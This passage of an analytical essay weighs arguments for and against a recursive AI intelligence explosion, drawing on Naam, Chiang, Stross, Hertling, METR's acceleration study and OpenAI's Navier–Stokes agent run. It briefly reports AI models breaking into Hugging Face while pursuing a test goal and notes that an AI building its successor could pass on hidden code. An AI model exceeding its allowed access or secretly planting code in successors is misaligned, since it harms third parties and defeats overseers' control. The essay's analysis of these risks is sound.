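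Large numbers of AI researchers could make up for some of these weaknesses. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts that they would achieve much more than a smaller group. In the experiments he reviewed, adding agents helped to solve many problems quickly, but the gains on harder problems soon shrank. If AI research is like that, λ is low, which lowers r. The record of human research does not settle this because it shows only the ratio of λ to β for teams that grew from year to year. But many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which suggests that adding agents sometimes helps with very hard problems too.

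### Whether AI research has sped up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its code. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, progress will slow unless effort rises, and AI may have contributed a great deal just to keep the pace steady. DeepMind's result shows that automating most coding is not enough to produce an obvious acceleration. It doesn't establish that r is below 1, because research was still far from fully automated and steady progress is compatible with any value of r.

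In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a longer record of how well the company's models predict computer code from its own files after the main stage of training. The measure is a loss, so lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

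The earlier period makes a flattering comparison because, as Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning, which this loss does not measure. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and the company tested its models on only a small amount of text.

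A falling loss reflects bigger computers as well as better software, so it cannot give the growth rate of A. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. A change of method can also cause an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures showed no speed-up.

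Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics quite suddenly, after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks many discoveries about training could come in a similar way, as early as 2027. He acknowledges that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can check a proof without training another model, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about a field where computing power may limit progress.

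The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's November study of Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the initial acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

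METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that skeptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about the missing data, or observed that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that AI progress across the industry had accelerated but that each further gain cost more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

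Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, r could still be below 1. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β, so a large increase in effort speeds up research whatever the value of β. If r is below 1, the extra speed fades as ideas get harder to find, unless companies keep adding people and computers. If r is above 1 and computing power does not limit research, fully automated research would keep accelerating without more people or computers. The two cases look the same at first, and METR's comparison covers only one year of faster progress.

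## Corporations and civilization as minds that already improve themselves

Naam also looked for an existing case of recursive self-improvement. In the first of his 2014 posts, he described corporations as entities "with vastly greater than human intelligence" and observed that many of them work on making themselves more intelligent, yet "not one has achieved transcendence". His favorite example was the chipmaker Intel. He estimated that it used the brains of tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and better software for designing them. The new processors ran the new software, and together they helped produce the next generation.

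This loop helped drive Moore's law, which Naam found impressive. But each doubling took roughly the same time, and Intel's self-improvement never became runaway growth.

### Why Intel stayed on schedule

Intel's loop resembles Chalmers's speed explosion, except that people do much of the designing at Intel, and a faster chip does not make an engineer think faster. Suppose designing a chip takes a year of human thought followed by a year of computing, and each new chip halves the computing time. Successive designs then take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and no design takes less than a year. If the chips did the thinking as well, each design would take half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example. A loop with people in it should therefore keep a fairly steady pace, even if a loop without them would keep accelerating.

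As Thorstad noted, even that steady pace took more and more research effort. Sales of better chips helped to pay for the additional engineers. But it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate an engineer. If Intel could have turned each year's profits into experienced chip designers overnight, its doubling times might have shrunk.

Intel was probably not improving its own intelligence either. A better processor speeds up Intel's computers but doesn't change its managers or meetings. In Good's argument, each machine designs one that is better at design, whereas Intel mostly designs better tools and sells them to everyone.

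Naam also concluded from the size of these organizations that the first AI to surpass a human being would not surpass everyone who had built it, especially if one counts the people who developed its hardware, the metallurgy and the photolithography (the printing of circuits onto chips with light). He estimated that all these people number in the tens of thousands, possibly hundreds of thousands. He wrote that such an AI would not take over the world, though it might get some good job offers. This AI is much weaker than the one in his calculation, which started with an AI twice as capable as its whole team.

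### Slow AIs

In December 2017, Stross and Chiang both described corporations as a kind of AI. They were more interested in what corporations pursue than in how fast corporations improve. Cory Doctorow agreed with them, and wrote in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) that a corporation is a "slow AI" that shows what happens when people build something to maximize one kind of growth at the expense of every moral consideration.

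In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross rejected the singularity as a way to understand the future and offered corporations as a better guide. He dated the arrival of AI to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. A company is legally a person. It has goals, and it can replace its employees much as a body replaces cells. Stross compared companies to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that has the sole goal of making paperclips and ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into them. Whatever a company sells, it also has to bring in revenue, or it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over.

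Stross's main example was the car industry, along with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. Traffic accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, deaths he called a side effect of the drive to sell new cars. Governments have forced carmakers to make cars much safer, but regulators often come from the industries they regulate, and they tend to act late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, which warn people that a website is tracking them, would have been useful in the mid-1990s but appeared in 2011. Stross expected the law to cope even worse with electronic AI, which changes faster than companies do.

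*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) started from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that decides to cover the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such an AI could solve problems no human can, yet could not stop and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He called this ability insight. Then he realized that corporations lack it too, because the market does not reward executives for using theirs. He concluded that Silicon Valley's billionaires feared an AI that would behave as they did, "a devil in their own image". He thought their fear was probably genuine but was not evidence of a real threat. In a 2021 interview quoted in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* (Olsen), he said that most fears of technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism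 will use it.

In *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (Digitopoly, 2017), an economist doubted that real companies are so single-minded. Chiang had argued that Facebook offered no paid version without advertising because its true goal was to show people ads. The economist thought the reason was that few users would pay more than Facebook earns from the ads. He also believed that competition authorities restrain the big technology companies. If he was right, even the slow AIs weigh costs and respond to threats, so they are poor models of a machine that does neither.

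Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in January 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that corporations and future AIs may both pursue a goal and ignore most of what people value, but he did not see how that resemblance made the danger from AI imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he argued, and nobody takes this as proof that engineers will never build such a plant. Alexander was also wary of explaining beliefs by hidden motives, because people can do this to any belief. Many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and Hollywood's record of sexual harassment has no bearing on whether they are right. He added that the worry about AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

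Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point of Chiang's essay, which they took to be about capitalism. It was mostly about capitalism, but Chiang also dismissed the danger from AI, and Alexander was right that the comparison with corporations gives no grounds for this. Alexander also had an answer to the puzzle about insight. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on what they know. A strawberry-picking AI could likewise understand that nobody wants to live in a strawberry field and still keep planting strawberries.

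The comparison with corporations therefore supports Naam less than it seems to. Companies have changed slowly enough for voters, courts and regulators to respond, but according to Stross those responses still often fail. If he is right, a soft takeoff could cause serious trouble without becoming a hard one.

### Chiang's case against Good

Chiang opened his 2021 *New Yorker* essay on self-improvement with Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk who defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of. Anselm reasoned that God must exist, because a God who exists is greater than one who does not. Critics have long objected that a definition cannot make anything exist. Chiang thought Good had reasoned like Anselm when he defined an ultraintelligent machine and then deduced an intelligence explosion from the definition.

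The comparison exposes a real gap in Good's argument. His machine is by definition better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, but that does not mean it can design a machine better than itself. The best high jumper in the world can clear bars that nobody else can, but some bars are still too high for her. However, Good gave separate, if rough, reasons for thinking that engineers would probably build his machine. He never argued that it must exist because he could define it. Like Felten's argument, Chiang's criticism shows that an explosion is not certain but leaves open whether it is likely.

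Chiang then applied the same idea to people. If intelligence worked as Good supposed, someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, and that person could take the next step. Chiang saw no reason to believe that intelligence works this way. The blogger cowtrix replied in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* that these steps sound impossible only because they are so large. Going from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps lead to 350. This argument works only if the fiftieth step is still possible. Naam's machines with k = 2 improve at every step, but by too little to ever pass level 4. A better objection is that brains are a poor test case. No genius can rewire a colleague's neurons to see what happens, but an engineer can change any number inside an artificial neural network, test the result and undo the change.

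Some believers in an intelligence explosion say that people can make a system smarter without fully understanding it. Chiang answered that they must be assuming hidden "intelligence knobs" that a clever enough person could find and turn. According to cowtrix, AI researchers had already found the main one, which is computing power. Events since 2021 support cowtrix's view, because companies have made their models far more capable by training them with much more computing power, while still understanding little of what happens inside them. But an AI cannot get more computing power just by thinking, because somebody has to make the chips, pay for them and supply the electricity.

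Chiang also doubted that speed alone would help. He argued that running an AI program as good as an average human programmer a hundred times as fast for a year would be like locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with a single programming task. The writer de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, agreed that an isolated mind would get nowhere, but could not think of anyone in AI research who would isolate one. Search engines and neural networks already draw constantly on what people write and do. An AI agent with access to colleagues' results, a library and computers for experiments is in a much better position than Chiang's prisoner, though it still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

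Programmers can make a program very good at a task if they know what inputs to expect, but it is hard to optimize for every possible situation at once. Chiang thought that an intelligence explosion would require general ability to improve without limit. It would not require this, because the limit could be several orders of magnitude above human intelligence, as cowtrix pointed out.

### The compiler that improves itself once

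Chiang's example of a program that does improve itself was the compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces fast programs, but translates it with an old compiler that produces slow ones. The new compiler will itself run slowly. If the programmer then uses it to translate its own source code, the result is a faster version of the same compiler. Translating the source code again with this faster version produces an identical program, so repeating the procedure brings no further improvement.

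The improvement stops because a compiler must not change what a program does. A compiler can make the new compiler run faster but cannot give it a better method of translation, since somebody would have to invent that method and write it down. An AI that does research doesn't have this restriction and can write source code that nobody has written before, as the models in METR's contest did. The compiler example does show that a program's ability to work on itself is not enough for repeated improvement, because each round also needs a new idea.

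According to cowtrix, the compiler analogy is good but points to a danger that Chiang overlooked. A malicious programmer can make a compiler insert hidden code into every later version of itself, even though the source code looks clean. People who let one AI build the next may also be unable to see what it passes on.

### Civilization as the thing that improves

Chiang thought recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole", a phrase de Vries quotes with approval. Scientists build on each other's work, and nobody invents much alone. Chiang's example was the Manhattan Project, which he thought had required the combined populations of the United States and Europe in 1942. An AI as clever as one person would contribute about as much to such a project as one more person.

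If civilization is the one proven case of recursive self-improvement, its history should give some idea of how such a process behaves. Growth has sped up over the long run, as Christiano reminded Felten. In his Leipzig talk, Stross said economic growth before the modern era was no more than about 0.1% a year, compared with a typical 3% for the world economy in recent decades. Growth therefore became about thirty times faster as civilization improved itself, which is more encouraging to believers than Chiang intended. The change took centuries, though, so it is a precedent for a very soft takeoff rather than a hard one.

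One common explanation of the speed-up is that more people had more ideas, and better ideas, especially in farming, fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra wealth no longer produced more people to have ideas. AI could restore the loop, because a company that can run AI researchers can spend its income on more of them without waiting for them to grow up.

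De Vries, who shares many of Chiang's doubts, thought Chiang had overlooked how closely AI and civilization develop together. People use AI, study it and improve it, and it helps them with their work. Chiang's argument therefore does not rule out an acceleration, but the question becomes how much many machines could add to everyone else's efforts, rather than whether one machine can improve itself.

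### What a firm cannot copy

The main difference between a company and a population of AIs is that AIs can be copied. Intel cannot duplicate its best engineer, run her a hundred times as fast, or merge what two of her have learned on different projects. An AI company can copy a model as easily as any other file and, within limits, run it faster on better hardware. It can also merge what copies learn during training. Engineers routinely divide the data among many copies of a network and average the resulting adjustments. Current models do not keep learning from their daily work, as Bostrom complained, so copies at work have to share what they find by messaging one another.

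Naam's claim that the first smarter-than-human AI would be weaker than the community behind it depends heavily on whether the AI can be copied. Suppose that 10,000 people spend a generation building an AI as capable as one of them, and that his k is 2, so a mind's level grows with the square root of the research behind it. Working alone and starting from nothing, the AI could do only a ten-thousandth as much research as the team did, so it could design a successor only a hundredth as capable as itself. But if it made 10,000 copies of itself, and they worked together as well as the people had, they would match the team, and every further copy would put them ahead.

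In 2014, Hertling argued that only one chess program had to be good for machines' total capacity for chess to far exceed humanity's, because millions of computers could run it. He expected the same of general intelligence. He agreed with Naam that the first generally intelligent AI would be less intelligent than all its makers together, but thought that within twenty years it would become "an entire civilization" of fast-thinking copies with motives unlike ours. Hertling was willing to call this soft takeoff a singularity, much in Vinge's sense, because people could not foresee what came next and probably could not control it.

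Hertling assumed that the first AI would need 10,000 computers to run, so copies would have to wait for cheaper hardware. But training one of today's neural networks takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a model therefore already owns enough computers to run a great many copies, which makes Hertling's soft takeoff too slow in this respect.

His chess example has a weakness, however. A million computers can play a million games of chess at once, but they cannot combine to play one game a million times as well. Copying helps with work that divides into separate pieces, such as answering customers' questions. Whether it helps with a single hard problem depends on how well the copies can divide the problem and use one another's results.

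### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, for which the credit remains in dispute, is the most striking example so far of copies working on one problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. OpenAI's model proved that it can. As reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company ran roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The agents worked in groups that could communicate and run code, according to The Brighter Side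 of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*

These figures come to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. On average, each agent wrote about 40 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as a person speaks, and sent only about three messages an hour. OpenAI had first run nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It then increased the number a hundredfold, all in less than two weeks. No company could hire people that fast, let alone 10,000 mathematicians of the same standard who could all start at once.

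The two runs were on different problems, so comparing them does not show how much the extra 9,900 agents added. A smaller group might have found the proof in a few more days. Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well, because an agent can test an idea without a laboratory and Lean can catch an error that thousands of copies of the same model might all miss. A company that designs chips or drugs gets its answers more slowly and has to pay for each one. Still, the result is strong evidence against using Intel as a fair model of what AI can do, because Intel took decades to assemble its tens of thousands of minds and OpenAI assembled a comparable number in days for a single problem.

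### Where the loop still needs people and factories

The 10,000 agents did not form a self-improving civilization of their own. By OpenAI's account, they started work because the company had heard rumors that two human researchers had solved a major problem. People at OpenAI chose the targets and decided to use more agents. The agents drew on two centuries of human mathematics, and their proof, like Intel's processors, did not improve the minds that produced it. That fits Chiang's view that a large community makes progress without any single mind making itself smarter.

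The agents also needed hardware. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running twice as many copies at the same speed takes twice as many chips. De Vries mentions Anatoly Dneprov's story *Crabs on the Island*, in which mechanical crabs build copies of themselves and spread exponentially, and remarks that real ones would run out of metal. AI companies would likewise run out of chips, though they could suddenly increase the number of AI researchers once by taking computers from paying customers. After that, they would have to wait for more hardware or make the software more efficient through research whose returns are uncertain. Chip factories take years to build and depend on specialized suppliers, whose machines and materials still come from the tens of thousands of people Naam was counting.

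## The claim that nobody would build such a machine

Somebody also has to want a self-improving machine enough to pay for it. Stross, Sterling and Naam each doubted that anyone would, for overlapping reasons.

Vinge assumed that engineers will reach superhuman AI by first matching a human being. In the 2011 essay that CodeProject reprints, Stross called that first stage unlikely. He reasoned that human intelligence grows out of human physiology and lasted because it helped primates survive, so most of it is no use to people who build machines to do work. They want software that understands language and takes hints, without sleeping for nearly a third of the time, turning lazy, or having motivations of its own. Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination, or a robot housekeeper that watched sports on television all day.

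Stross also foresaw legal and moral trouble. If conscious intelligence is what makes human life valuable, shutting down a conscious program might be murder. He called such questions "huge show-stoppers" and thought society might restrict research on conscious programs, as it restricts destructive research on human embryos.

Sterling argued in his 2013 answer for Edge that a singularity "has no business model" and that no major power group wanted to provoke one. He thought it deserved no more worry than a Martian landing.

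In 2014, Naam saw three obstacles to sentient AI. Nobody knew how to build it, and decades of AI theory had produced nothing that resembled sentience. Companies had no incentive to try, because a search engine gains nothing from having feelings, and the research might take decades at unlimited cost. A sentient machine would also raise questions that no investor or university wants to face, such as whether its owner could turn it off, whether researchers could experiment on it, and what to do if it asked for privacy or the vote. Naam expected these questions to slow research tremendously. He agreed that people would like an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with others on their behalf. But he thought its apparent personality could be "all artifice", and that customers would probably prefer it that way.

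### A self centered on somebody else

Stross did describe one kind of conscious AI that people might want. He credited the idea to Schroeder and used it in his novel *Rule 34*. The idea treats consciousness as a mechanism that models what happens inside a body. Most people apply the model to their own body, but brain damage can change this. Some patients project their sense of identity onto an outside object, and others are convinced they are dead although they know their body is alive. If a mind can locate its self outside its own body, engineers might build an AI whose sense of self is centered on its user.

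Such an AI would perceive the user's needs as its own and have no competing interests. Stross accepted that it might endanger its user by accident, but he thought it would be no more likely to attack the user than people are to shoot themselves in the head. He thought the AI was equally unlikely to raise its own intelligence in pursuit of different goals, and compared that to a person's right hand growing a motorcycle and riding off.

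This design would remove one motive for rebellion, but it would not make the AI safe for anyone else, since the AI might treat other people as obstacles to its user's goals. It might also want to become more intelligent after all, because a cleverer assistant can do more for its user. Unlike a hand, which has no goals and so never wants to improve itself, this AI would have all of its user's goals. Stross offered the idea as a way out of the ethical problem, and an AI that wanted nothing for itself would presumably not demand rights, but it might still be able to suffer.

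### From intelligence to sentience

All three writers assumed that a machine with general intelligence would also have feelings and a will of its own. Naam wrote in the summary of one post that very little work on "strong AI" was happening, but his supporting argument was about sentience. Sterling listed the lack of "self-aware" machines among his reasons for thinking no singularity was coming. Stross took a human-equivalent AI to be one with human motivations.

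Naam's own examples count against this assumption. He wrote that people once imagined a machine would need sentience to play chess, prove theorems, answer the telephone or recognize speech, and that they were wrong. He concluded that companies could sell very useful software without making it sentient. But designing better AI, which is all that Good's argument requires, might not take sentience either.

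Even if the assumption is true and general intelligence requires sentience, it doesn't support the conclusion, because a company that wants general intelligence then has a commercial reason to build a sentient machine. If general intelligence doesn't require sentience, the company can build a generally intelligent machine that isn't sentient. The argument works only if sentience is unavoidable and causes so much trouble that buyers would give up general intelligence to avoid it. Naam's ethical questions are a reason to think they might, but his example of an opinionated car is not, because replacing a taxi driver doesn't require general intelligence.

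When Dvorsky and Naam debated the singularity in 2014, Dvorsky said he did not understand why sentience kept coming up. He argued that a machine does not have to feel anything to transform human life or make a colossal mistake. He had already made the same complaint about Sterling in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (Dvorsky, 2013), where he called it a common misconception that the singularity would come from attempts to build self-aware copies of the human brain. He expected it to come from specialized systems instead. Schroeder made a similar point in his own 2011 essay on the singularity, writing that "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver". If so, a powerful machine's behavior depends on its aims, whether or not it is conscious.

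The economist Robin Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would probably agree that designers will make AI helpful and leave out human failings where they can. But he thought one could infer little from this about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether the growth will be concentrated in one place, or how fast the world economy will then grow. Hanson himself had just published doubts about self-improving AI, and Stross had linked to them.

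Hanson's criticism is correct. A perfectly obedient AI could still speed up AI research, and whether the speed-up grows or fades depends on the returns to research. Stross may have cared less about the forecast than his essay suggests. A reader of Hanson's blog quoted a comment in which Stross wrote that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was mainly tired of fans who demanded to know exactly when they could upload themselves.

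### Hertling's three answers

Hertling replied to each of Naam's obstacles. He answered the lack of a theory by comparing AI to aviation. People had studied and flown gliders for nearly a century before the Wright brothers, and powered flight became practical once someone added an engine. AI might also be missing a single part. He added that evolution had produced sentience without any theory.

The remark about evolution weakens Naam's case more than Hertling claimed. Sentience evolved without being a goal, so a training process that nobody designed to produce it might do so too. Companies could then build a sentient machine unintentionally, even if they had no incentive to build one.

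Hertling said companies and governments were already spending billions of dollars on general AI. His main examples, the American BRAIN project and the European Human Brain Project, were largely neuroscience, so they were weak evidence. He was more convincing about what customers want. At a conference he had asked who would like Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, and more than half the audience raised their hands. Lonely old people might want company, and some patients might prefer an artificial psychologist. Above all, he thought buyers want AI that takes initiative, such as a self-driving car that looks for a faster route or a customer service program that tries to please the customer while keeping costs down.

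Hertling said that these products need "something like opinions and sentience", by which he meant goals, the motivation to meet them, and flexible ways of doing so. A machine can have all of these without feeling anything. A chess program pursues checkmate and changes its plan when the opponent moves, yet few people think it is sentient. Hertling was right that companies have good reason to build machines that pursue goals, but he did not show that they have a reason to build sentient ones.

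On ethics, he answered that moral problems had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs, biological weapons or the internal combustion engine. The comparison is imperfect, because those inventions harm bystanders, while Naam was worried about harm to the thing under study. Ethics committees do slow down medical experiments on people, but they can do so because everyone agrees that people can suffer, and nobody can yet show that a machine can.

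### Eight hundred billion dollars

Sterling's version is the easiest to test, because companies publish what they spend. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $801 billion in 2026. The article cites Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, who expects the construction of AI data centers to average 3.6% of American output from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for railways between 1870 and 1890.

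These totals include spending on things other than AI. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of the company's $220 billion would go to AI (NDTV Profit, *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*). Sterling had thought Google was too commercial to finance anything of the kind, but its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

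AI also has more than a billion users, but whether they will pay enough is less clear. In *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Hong (2026) reports a calculation by the research firm Gartner that data centers need to bring in $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will get no more than $3.6 trillion. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts the combined AI revenue of Microsoft and Amazon at $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against capital spending of about $400 billion. That spending goes toward buildings and equipment that last for several years, so one year's revenue does not have to cover it. Still, the five companies in the Irish Times total expect to spend $93 billion more in 2026 than their operations bring in.

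Sterling could therefore be right that the business loses money. But he argued that no company would finance such a project, and companies have done so without knowing whether it would be profitable. In earlier booms, investors often lost their money while what they had paid for survived. By 2001, only a small fraction of the optical fiber laid in America was in use, and several telecom companies went bankrupt, but internet traffic later filled the network. AI chips go out of date much faster than fiber, so a crash now would leave behind less of lasting value. Such a crash could delay a singularity by years, but that is a much weaker claim than saying nobody wants to build one.

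Dvorsky had predicted most of this in his reply to Sterling. He cited an AI researcher's estimate that replacing keyword search with software that answers questions would be worth about a trillion dollars. He also expected an arms race, since the Pentagon would not let other countries get ahead. Naam agreed with him about the military in their debate the following year. An enemy can jam the radio signals that control a drone, and human pilots react slowly, so Naam thought a country with autonomous drones would have an edge. He therefore accepted that at least one wealthy buyer, the military, would want machines that act without waiting for instructions.

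### Superintelligence as a company goal

Some of this money goes to laboratories that openly aim to exceed human ability. In March 2025, TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* reported that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars that year "in pursuit of superhuman capabilities". Altman and Musk expected that within four years their systems would match or outperform people at most work that needs only a laptop. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

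Anthropic has described part of Good's loop to investors. In the filing for its stock market debut in November 2026, it wrote that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, the company also said in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. In a record-setting debut, investors bought shares in a company that presents AI's help in building AI as part of its business.

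Nobody is paying for the human era to end, as Sterling might answer, but a business can cause an outcome that nobody wants. Stross made this point himself in his talk on corporations, where he treated traffic deaths as a side effect of selling cars. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones*, whom Dvorsky quotes, said in 2013 that a singularity, if it happened, would be "a natural evolution of AI", whether or not anyone had a business model for it. Some of the people now building AI think the worst outcome is possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

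### Servants with initiative

Stross expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". This has held up well as a description of what companies sell. The leading products are assistants that respond to users' requests, and no company advertises one as a new person with interests of its own. Naam's AI secretary, with its imitation personality, closely resembles a modern chatbot.

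Both writers underestimated how much independence customers would want in a servant. Companies now give AI agents a goal and let them work for hours or days, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem, and the agents choose most of the steps themselves. Hertling's prediction about initiative was better. AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons, whereas Naam assumed that nobody would want a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighborhoods.

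An assistant with initiative can do harm without wanting to rebel. Stross thought people would risk disaster only if they "harbour self-destructive impulses". But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to complete a test that people had given them. Neither company wanted the break-in, and no self-destructive impulse was involved. The models pursued their assigned goal at the expense of a company that had no part in the test. Schroeder's AI with a user-centered self has the same weakness, because it could serve its user at the expense of others.

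Stross still does not regard such systems as minds. In a passage reproduced in *August 2026 AI links* (2026), he sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience" and describes these large language models as word-association mechanisms with no body. If he is right, machines have solved famous mathematical problems and written most of Anthropic's new code without sentience. That would undermine his 2011 argument that buyers' dislike of conscious machines would keep superhuman AI from being built.

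### The argument over who decides

The public argument among AI leaders in November 2026 gives the skeptics some support. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Mills's sources said it was common inside Anthropic to think that humanity should hand some decisions to such systems.

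Rival executives had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all control over their future was "a terrible sales pitch". Sterling had said much the same about the singularity thirteen years earlier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted AI to take over from humans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security". He compared government by AI to autocracy, which its defenders have always recommended as faster and more decisive than democracy. He also thought his critics had confused AI that runs the world with AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug.

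That distinction is clear for a single car but harder to maintain as the tasks grow. The Straits Times reported that Amodei himself had favored handing decisions to AI when lives or safety depend on them, in a February interview with *The New York Times*. People who run hospitals, power grids and armies all make such decisions. If machines made nearly all of them, the people formally in charge might have little left to decide. Amodei complained that some chief executives call AI "just a tool" but do nothing different in their own products.

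The executives' statements show that hardly anyone in the industry will publicly defend a machine that rules people, as Stross and Sterling would have predicted. They are weaker evidence about what companies will build, since every company in the dispute continues to develop more capable and independent systems. Amodei accepted in the same post that recursive self-improvement might need limits. He did not expect that Claude could safely build one leading model after another entirely by itself, but he did not say where the limit should be.

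### If the machines can feel

Naam's prediction about the ethics of sentience has only partly come true. Some laboratories now take the question seriously. In 2025 Anthropic started a research program on the welfare of its models, let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve its publicly released models. That same year Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued instead that companies should avoid building AI that appears conscious, because people would come to believe in its feelings and campaign for its rights. His position is close to what Stross and Naam thought companies would want.

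None of these measures has noticeably slowed the development of more capable models. But Naam's forecast was about a machine that "truly is sentient", and no accepted test can identify one. Companies can keep training, copying and retiring their models without knowing whether they are sentient. If a convincing test showed that they were, Naam's prediction could be properly checked, because the owners of millions of running copies would have to decide whether they could still turn them off.

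## The claim that the brain is too complex to understand or copy

Even a company that wanted to build a humanlike mind might not know how. In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that nobody would know how for a very long time. "The Singularity Isn't Near" reversed the title of Kurzweil's book and disputed his date of 2045.

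### The complexity brake

In a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil had used to predict exponential progress, is not a physical law. It extends past rates of progress into the future, and such trends hold "until they don't". It also relies on a steady supply of more powerful hardware, but a faster computer running today's software only gets the same results sooner. They thought a singularity would need much more capable software, which nobody could write without first understanding the foundations of human cognition. Scientists, in their view, were "just scraping the surface" of this.

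AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) describes three ways to get the software: developing a detailed science of the brain, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045.

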